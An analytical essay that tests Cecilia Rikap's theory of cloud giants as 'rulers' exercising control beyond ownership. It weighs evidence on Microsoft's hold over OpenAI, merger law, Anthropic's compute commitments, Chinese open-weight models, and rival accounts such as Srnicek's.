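Rikap interviewed 112 people at the world's largest firms for *The Rulers*. Interviews can explain things that counts of investments or patents leave out, such as why a customer stays with a supplier. Her lecture slides *Planning (AI) innovation* quote several insiders without identifying which, if any, were among the 112. A senior software engineer at AWS told Rikap that Amazon tries to make its system "sticky" and that moving to another cloud "takes months of planning". This agrees with Ofcom's findings and adds the engineer's view that Amazon makes leaving difficult on purpose.

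An AI scientist at the Chinese company Megvii had not seen Chinese companies building anything like ChatGPT before its release. The night after, the scientist said, everyone was talking about making a Chinese version, and funding followed. OpenAI had changed what other companies worked on without investing in them or signing a contract with them, but they were copying a success, and OpenAI had no say in what they did next.

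Readers cannot tell how typical a few quotations are, because Rikap chose both whom to interview and what to quote. Employees may also know little about their company's plans. An interviewee from Alibaba's international cloud business, discussing whether the company wanted to set a standard through open-source AI, said "I don't know the company decision". Even a well-informed employee of Microsoft or Amazon can describe only what the company intended. Evidence on whether a partner could have refused has to come from the partner or from what happened when it tried to refuse.

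### Does Microsoft control OpenAI?

The main objection to Rikap's theory is that neither a minority stake nor a supply contract amounts to control. Founders often ignore investors' advice, and a company may depend on its electricity supplier without taking orders from it. The objection matters because Rikap's claims are broad. In *The Rulers*, quoted in Jacobin's *The Cloud Cartel Has Created a Global Rentier Economy* (2026), she describes the three cloud giants as "capable of controlling nearly every organization and nation reliant on AI".

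Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI is the best test of Rikap's argument, since she calls OpenAI a Microsoft "satellite". She incorrectly writes that Microsoft owned 49 per cent of OpenAI. The figure came from press reports about Microsoft's share of the profits of OpenAI's commercial arm, and Microsoft stated in December 2023 that it owned no part of OpenAI. Microsoft received an ordinary ownership stake of about 27 per cent when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025.

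In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to him and any colleagues who wanted to follow, and he returned to OpenAI within days. Microsoft could not prevent the firing, but its offer made it much harder for the board to stand by its decision.

Two competition authorities then examined Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI more closely. British merger law distinguishes "material influence" over a company from control, and a move from influence to control can count as a new merger. In March 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 and still had a high level of it, but did not control OpenAI's commercial policy. The partnership therefore did not qualify for a merger investigation.

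In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had obtained shares of revenue and various rights to consultation, some control or exclusivity. The AI developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder to switch suppliers and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers. They did not conclude that the deals were illegal.

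Both inquiries support Rikap's view that Microsoft had unusual power over a company it did not own, though the CMA stopped short of calling it control. The terms have also changed in OpenAI's favour:

- **From 2019:** OpenAI had to use Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft later had the exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's GPT models through its cloud.
- **January 2025:** OpenAI could use other clouds, but Microsoft had the right to take on the work first.
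- **October 2025:** Microsoft gave up that right, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.
- **July 2026:** Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, reported that Microsoft no longer had exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products.

In the same month, Amazon completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI for a stake of roughly 5 per cent, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Rikap had treated OpenAI's inability to offer ChatGPT on other clouds as proof of Microsoft's superior power, but OpenAI has now negotiated an end to that exclusivity.

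Microsoft also needs OpenAI. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) takes its figure from an analysis of Microsoft's filings. Getting most of its AI revenue from one customer gives Microsoft good reason to keep OpenAI happy.

Control beyond ownership consists of steering a company and profiting from it. Microsoft's ability to steer OpenAI has declined since 2019, while its revenue from OpenAI has grown enormously. Calling OpenAI a "satellite" was reasonable, if exaggerated, in 2023, but by late 2026 it looked more like a very large customer with a long contract.

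### Other start-ups and the limits of merger law

OpenAI is unusually powerful for a start-up, and smaller ones may have less room to negotiate. SOMO's *The real winners of the AI Race*, a study from a Dutch research group that campaigns against corporate power, examined the 12 most valuable start-ups in generative AI. Ten relied on Amazon, Microsoft or Google for computing, and nine sold their models through these companies' platforms. Of the three that did not, Aleph Alpha stopped pursuing large models, and the other two lost most of their staff, Inflection to Microsoft and Adept to Amazon.

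SOMO shares many of Rikap's concerns but gathered its own evidence, company by company. It found widespread dependence, which does not amount to control. The most common supplier was Nvidia, whose chips 11 of the 12 companies used, and Rikap does not count Nvidia among her "rulers". Avoiding the cloud giants was also possible, though not easy. Elon Musk's xAI built its own data centre, and Hugging Face trained one model on a French public supercomputer.

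SOMO's example of the European Parliament shows how a cloud contract can narrow a customer's choice of AI models, even if the provider doesn't tell the customer which one to use. The Parliament used Anthropic's Claude for its historical archives. According to research by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, the Parliament had considered only models available on AWS, because the EU institutions already had a cloud agreement with Amazon.

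In an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Rikap says she thinks merger control misses such cases because authorities mainly look for takeovers between companies in the same market. A young AI company may have nothing to sell yet, or its product may complement the cloud instead of competing with it. A technology company can also hire a start-up's key people without buying the company, as Microsoft did with Inflection. Kim and Widder (2025), in *‘Big Cloud’ is Building Power via Pervasive Investments*, likewise think that critics focus too much on the largest mergers.

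The CMA's decision on OpenAI partly supports Rikap's argument. The authority began its inquiry in December 2023, more than four years after Microsoft gained influence over the company, and it could act only if that influence had since turned into control. But merger law covers more of these deals than she suggests. In 2024 the CMA treated Microsoft's hiring from Inflection as a merger, investigated it and cleared it because it did not expect a substantial loss of competition.

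Rikap wants competition authorities to map who produces knowledge together and who ends up owning it, so that they can act before a company gains too much market power. They would still need a rule for deciding when an investor or supplier has too much influence. An authority could list Google's 136 AI investments, for example, without knowing which of those companies would change their plans if Google asked.

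## Do the different routes lead to the same end?

Rikap published her comparison in 2023 and 2024. The four companies have since invested far more in AI, so their later choices are a fair test of her claim. The claim holds for a company if it continued to develop AI with outsiders and kept a disproportionate share of the results.

### Google

When Rikap compared the four companies, Google had the widest range of research but had made few AI products from it. Its best-known missed chance was the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Google's researchers published it in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT.

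By late 2025 Google's research was producing commercial results. In November it released Gemini 3, one of the strongest language models of that year, trained on TPUs, chips that Google designs itself. It also rents TPUs to other developers. One deal, with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, covers up to a million chips and more than a gigawatt of power, according to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Google's cloud revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $15.2 billion, up 34 per cent from a year earlier. In January 2026 Apple chose Gemini as a foundation for its own AI models.

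The success has been expensive. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions Google's plan to raise $80 billion for AI. Critical Takes' *Newsletter No 26* (2026) adds that the growing use of AI answers in search threatens Google's advertising profit.

Of Rikap's four labels, "university", the one for Google, has held up least well. Google turned basic research into a business advantage, but mostly with its own staff. Employees, including those at DeepMind, did much of the work on Gemini and the TPUs. That looks more like IBM's old in-house laboratories than a network of universities doing research for one company. Google has also become less open. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had begun to hold back some papers on generative AI for six months.

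### Amazon

Amazon now sells models from Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek and others alongside its own Nova models through Bedrock, its AI service. In November 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of Amazon's computing over seven years. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Amazon made its latest investment in Anthropic on 20 April 2026, with $5 billion at once and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets certain targets.

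"Secrecy" describes how Amazon treats its own research, and these deals don't contradict that. But it no longer describes how Amazon makes money from AI. Amazon sells access to other companies' models, so it has less need to hide its own.

Amazon does not own the knowledge in Claude, so most of this income is payment for computing. Amazon's AI chip, Trainium, fits Rikap's theory better. When Amazon raised its total investment in Anthropic to $8 billion in November 2024, Anthropic said that its engineers were helping to develop future versions of the chip and writing software for it. Amazon owns the improved chip and can sell it to anyone, even though both companies produced the knowledge behind it. Anthropic also gets cheaper computing from the work.

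### Microsoft

Rikap's map showed Microsoft as a bridge between AI researchers in China and the West, but much of that connection has since gone. In May 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft had asked 700 to 800 of its cloud and AI staff in China to consider moving abroad. Microsoft Research Asia, its Beijing laboratory, opened branches in Tokyo in November 2024 and Singapore in July 2025. That month, after an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, Microsoft also stopped using engineers in China to support the US Defense Department's cloud.

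The remaining ties are largely commercial. Microsoft added DeepSeek's R1 model to its cloud in January 2025, nine days after the Chinese company released it. Amazon and Google also sell DeepSeek's models, so this doesn't set Microsoft apart. A new count of joint papers would show how much research cooperation has survived.

The other half of the "frenemy" label, about competitors, has better support now than in 2020. In November 2025 Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing. Microsoft also develops its own language models, so it now competes with companies it invests in and sells to.

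### Meta

Meta has changed course more than the other three. It released Llama 4 in April 2025 to a poor reception. *Checking In on AI and the Big Five*, an article by the Stratechery analyst Ben Thompson, described a "five alarm fire" at Meta that summer. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put Scale's founder in charge of its AI work. In July Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Its next major model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 without downloadable weights.

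Rikap once grouped Meta with Google as companies pursuing the same end, but Meta now pays Google for computing power. In August 2025 it reportedly agreed to pay Google more than $10 billion for six years of cloud computing, and in September it signed a contract worth up to $14.2 billion with CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company. Meta is renting this capacity even though it spent $72 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, and its first estimate for 2026 was $115 billion to $135 billion.

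Meta's business hasn't suffered. The company took in about $201 billion in 2025, nearly all from advertising, and it uses AI to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Of Rikap's four labels, "application-centred" had the least evidence behind it but has turned out to be the most accurate. Meta fits her definition of an intellectual monopoly better through its data than through its research network, because billions of users produce the data and only Meta can use all of it.

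### Why *The Rulers* leaves Meta out

*The Rulers* concentrates on Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Rikap told Giussani that she doesn't want to single out companies arbitrarily, so she starts with the largest by stock-market value and asks where their power comes from. Some of these companies, led by the oil companies, extract and sell natural resources. A larger and faster-growing group captures knowledge, data and brands. This group includes Nvidia and Unilever, but Rikap thinks Nvidia's power is confined to chips and Unilever's to household goods. The cloud giants have "the largest panopticon of Western capitalism" as well as several chokepoints.

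In the same interview, Rikap says that Meta and Nvidia also produce research with outside organisations, but she doesn't group them with Google, Amazon and Microsoft because they cannot reach as much of the economy. Nvidia is trying to change that by investing in data centres that would rent out its chips independently of those three companies, which Rikap takes as a sign of how much the cloud matters.

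Rikap is therefore now making two claims. The first is that all four companies, among others, turn jointly produced knowledge or data into their own assets. The second is that only a company with a large cloud can also collect payments from firms in almost every industry. The 2023 comparison was about the first claim, so Meta still belongs in it. The book is mostly about the second, and only cloud owners reach that end.

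Regulators have made a similar, though not identical, distinction. TechRadar's *Is Big Tech's grip on global influence already unbreakable?* reported in August 2026 that the European Commission had moved to classify Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as "gatekeepers", a legal category for platforms with significant market power. The move did not include Google's cloud, which is smaller.

The panopticon is the less certain part of the argument. In *Les géants du numérique sont des prédateurs de la connaissance* (Noyon, 2026), Rikap says that metadata (records of who uses which service, when and how much) give the cloud giants a depth of information that Stalin could not have dreamed of. They certainly see a lot, but renting a computer to a bank doesn't entitle Amazon to read the bank's files, and knowing how much computing the bank uses is very different from planning its business. Her case would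 be much stronger with a few examples of decisions that a cloud giant could have made only with such information.

### Anthropic and its suppliers

Companies that make leading models without owning a large cloud are a hard case for Rikap's argument. OpenAI has loosened its ties to Microsoft. Anthropic is now the more revealing example because it published its finances in October 2026, before a planned sale of shares.

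Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, about 14 times that of a year earlier. Over the same six months, it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, a total of $12.1 billion, or 74 per cent of revenue.

Anthropic has also promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing. At least $389.9 billion of this will go to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business. The $475 billion is more than 14 years of revenue at the first-half rate, although revenue is growing fast. Anthropic owes much of the money no matter how little its customers use Claude, and many of them can leave at short notice.

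Rikap argues that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable because they hold only one segment of the industry, advanced models. She told Noyon that Nvidia's share price fell sharply in 2025 when DeepSeek showed that a good model could need less computing, and that something similar happened, to a lesser extent, to OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison is odd because neither company had publicly traded shares at the time, and both have grown enormously since. Nvidia also recovered, and Rikap describes it in the interview as the world's most valuable listed company.

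The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* makes a better argument for dependence. The quickest way to profit from AI is to sell the computing it needs, so the cloud owners are in the best position to profit whichever developer succeeds. They also gain as investors. Amazon reported a $12.3 billion increase in one quarter, mainly from its stake in Anthropic, according to capefearadvisors. And they compete with Anthropic while supplying it and marketing its products, which Anthropic acknowledged to investors as a risk.

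The case for calling Anthropic a rival is also strong. It runs its models on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, so no single supplier can easily dictate terms. In June 2026, Axios put it ahead of OpenAI in the AI race, crediting its early focus on business customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that it has $131 billion in hand, had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, and has a special class of share that will largely keep its founders in charge. The Anthropic stock behind Amazon's $12.3 billion gain carries no votes.

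Anthropic depends heavily on rented computing, but not on any single provider. Rikap's "control beyond ownership" includes steering what a company researches. There is plenty of evidence that the cloud giants profit from Anthropic, but none here that they decide what it researches. That could change if demand fell and Anthropic had to renegotiate its commitments, because its suppliers could then ask for something in return.

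### Chinese models on American clouds

Several Chinese companies offer powerful open-weight models. In July 2026, Moonshot and Alibaba each claimed to have nearly caught up with the leading American models, according to *L'IA made in China défie les géants de la Silicon Valley* (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026). Western companies use such models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that its customer-service assistant relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap.

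Even if a few American companies control AI through exclusive knowledge, Rikap does not think free models of similar quality would weaken them. In her report for Common Wealth, *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026), she points out that DeepSeek offers its models on the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A customer can switch to a Chinese model and keep paying the same cloud provider. Airbnb may be an example, since it has long been a customer of Amazon's cloud. Rikap made the argument at length in an earlier report, *Heads I Win, Tails I Win* (June 2025).

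She is right about the computing but says less about the model. Suppose a customer running a job on a closed model pays $4 for computing and $6 for the use of the model. With an open-weight model, the $6 largely disappears. The $4 goes to whichever company runs the model most cheaply, which could be Amazon, a smaller cloud or the customer's own data centre. The cloud giants can still gain overall if lower prices lead people to use much more AI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted such a rise in use when DeepSeek's model appeared.

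Free Chinese models also affect each company differently. Amazon has little to lose from them because it mainly sells computing. Google loses some of the advantage it gained with Gemini. Cheap competitors could also reduce OpenAI's revenue, of which Microsoft receives a share. In Rikap's terms, Chinese models reduce the rent on knowledge but leave the rent on infrastructure mostly intact.

A Chinese cloud would be a bigger challenge. Alibaba has one, and a popular model could bring it customers outside China. Rikap doesn't think this would help other countries much. She argues in the Common Wealth report that a world divided between American and Chinese technology would still be one of mass subordination. According to *Knowledge predators* (2026), Critical Takes' review of *The Rulers*, she instead wants a public cloud run by an autonomous international body and paid for by a tax on intellectual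 monopolies. The cloud might start with healthcare.

### What reviewers and other scholars make of it

Reviews of *The Rulers* have been mostly favourable. Critical Takes calls the book deeply researched and credits Rikap with explaining that large firms in other industries accept the cloud giants' terms because the newest technology helps them dominate their own markets. Christiaens, in *Big Tech and the rise of intellectual monopolies*, thinks the book fills a gap, since most critical books on AI are about companies' power over workers, consumers or governments, while Rikap writes about their power over other businesses.

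Christiaens also stretches the idea. He compares Google's parent company, Alphabet, to the owner of a film franchise, and treats YouTube, a university's AI ethics department and a local council as parts of the same "extended universe". Alphabet owns YouTube. It may fund the ethics department or sell software to the council, but either could refuse, and Rikap needs to show how hard refusing would be. Jacobin offers some evidence, reporting that most companies and even states that tried to bypass the three clouds gave up because of the cost and the risk of falling behind.

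In his book *Silicon Empires*, also published in 2026, Nick Srnicek sorts the companies by how they hope to profit from AI. The contents page lists one strategy each for Amazon, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Microsoft has no section of its own, but *AI interregnum*, a review of the book (Čerkez, 2026), places it with Amazon.

| | Rikap's label | Srnicek's strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Secrecy | Infrastructure: rent computing to as many users as possible |
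| Microsoft | Frenemy | Infrastructure, according to Čerkez |
| Google | University | Conglomerate: build AI tools for particular industries |
| Meta | Application-centred | Open |
| OpenAI | Microsoft's "satellite" | Frontier: build the most advanced general models |

Srnicek agrees with Rikap on a good deal. He writes of "control without ownership", for instance through hiring deals like Microsoft's with Inflection. But he separates the industry into chips, infrastructure, models and applications, and finds that competition varies widely between them. Nvidia has up to 92 per cent of the market for AI chips, and three companies have about 64 per cent of the cloud market, but as many as 96 organisations released models in 2023. The number of releases is a poor guide to who has the customers, but the difference in competition helps to explain why Anthropic could rise so quickly in models while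 nobody has displaced the three large clouds.

His account also better explains why the companies want different things from the government. According to Public Seminar (2026), Srnicek traces Washington's changing rules on chip exports to a conflict within the industry. Nvidia and other infrastructure companies want to sell abroad, while start-ups such as OpenAI want to limit foreign access to advanced chips. Rikap notices the same division in her Common Wealth report, but gives more weight to the alliance between the government and the largest companies. Some facts in the report are hard to reconcile with a theory that corporations rule. Nvidia had to give the government 25 per cent of its revenue from certain chip sales to China, and the Commerce Department temporarily banned foreign use of some Anthropic models. Rikap reads the ban as the government asserting its power within the alliance.

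Judging by the two reviews, Srnicek says less than Rikap about universities and unpaid contributors, whose work is central to her theory. The strategies he describes can also become outdated quickly. Meta was his example of openness, but it released a closed model within the first few months of the year the book was published.

Business analysts start from competition. Stratechery assesses Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon one at a time, as companies with different businesses that AI may help or harm. This approach explains Meta's alarm over Llama 4 and Google's problem with search, which Rikap's theory would not predict. It explains less about what happens to a university or a small software firm that works with one of the five.

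The transformer supports the view of ITIF, a Washington think tank that takes donations from technology companies and emphasises how corporate research benefits everyone else. Google paid for the work and published it, and competitors, including Chinese ones, built large businesses on it. ITIF explains this spread of knowledge better than Rikap does. It is less helpful in explaining why Anthropic, which learned from Google's published research, still has to rent Google's chips to use it.
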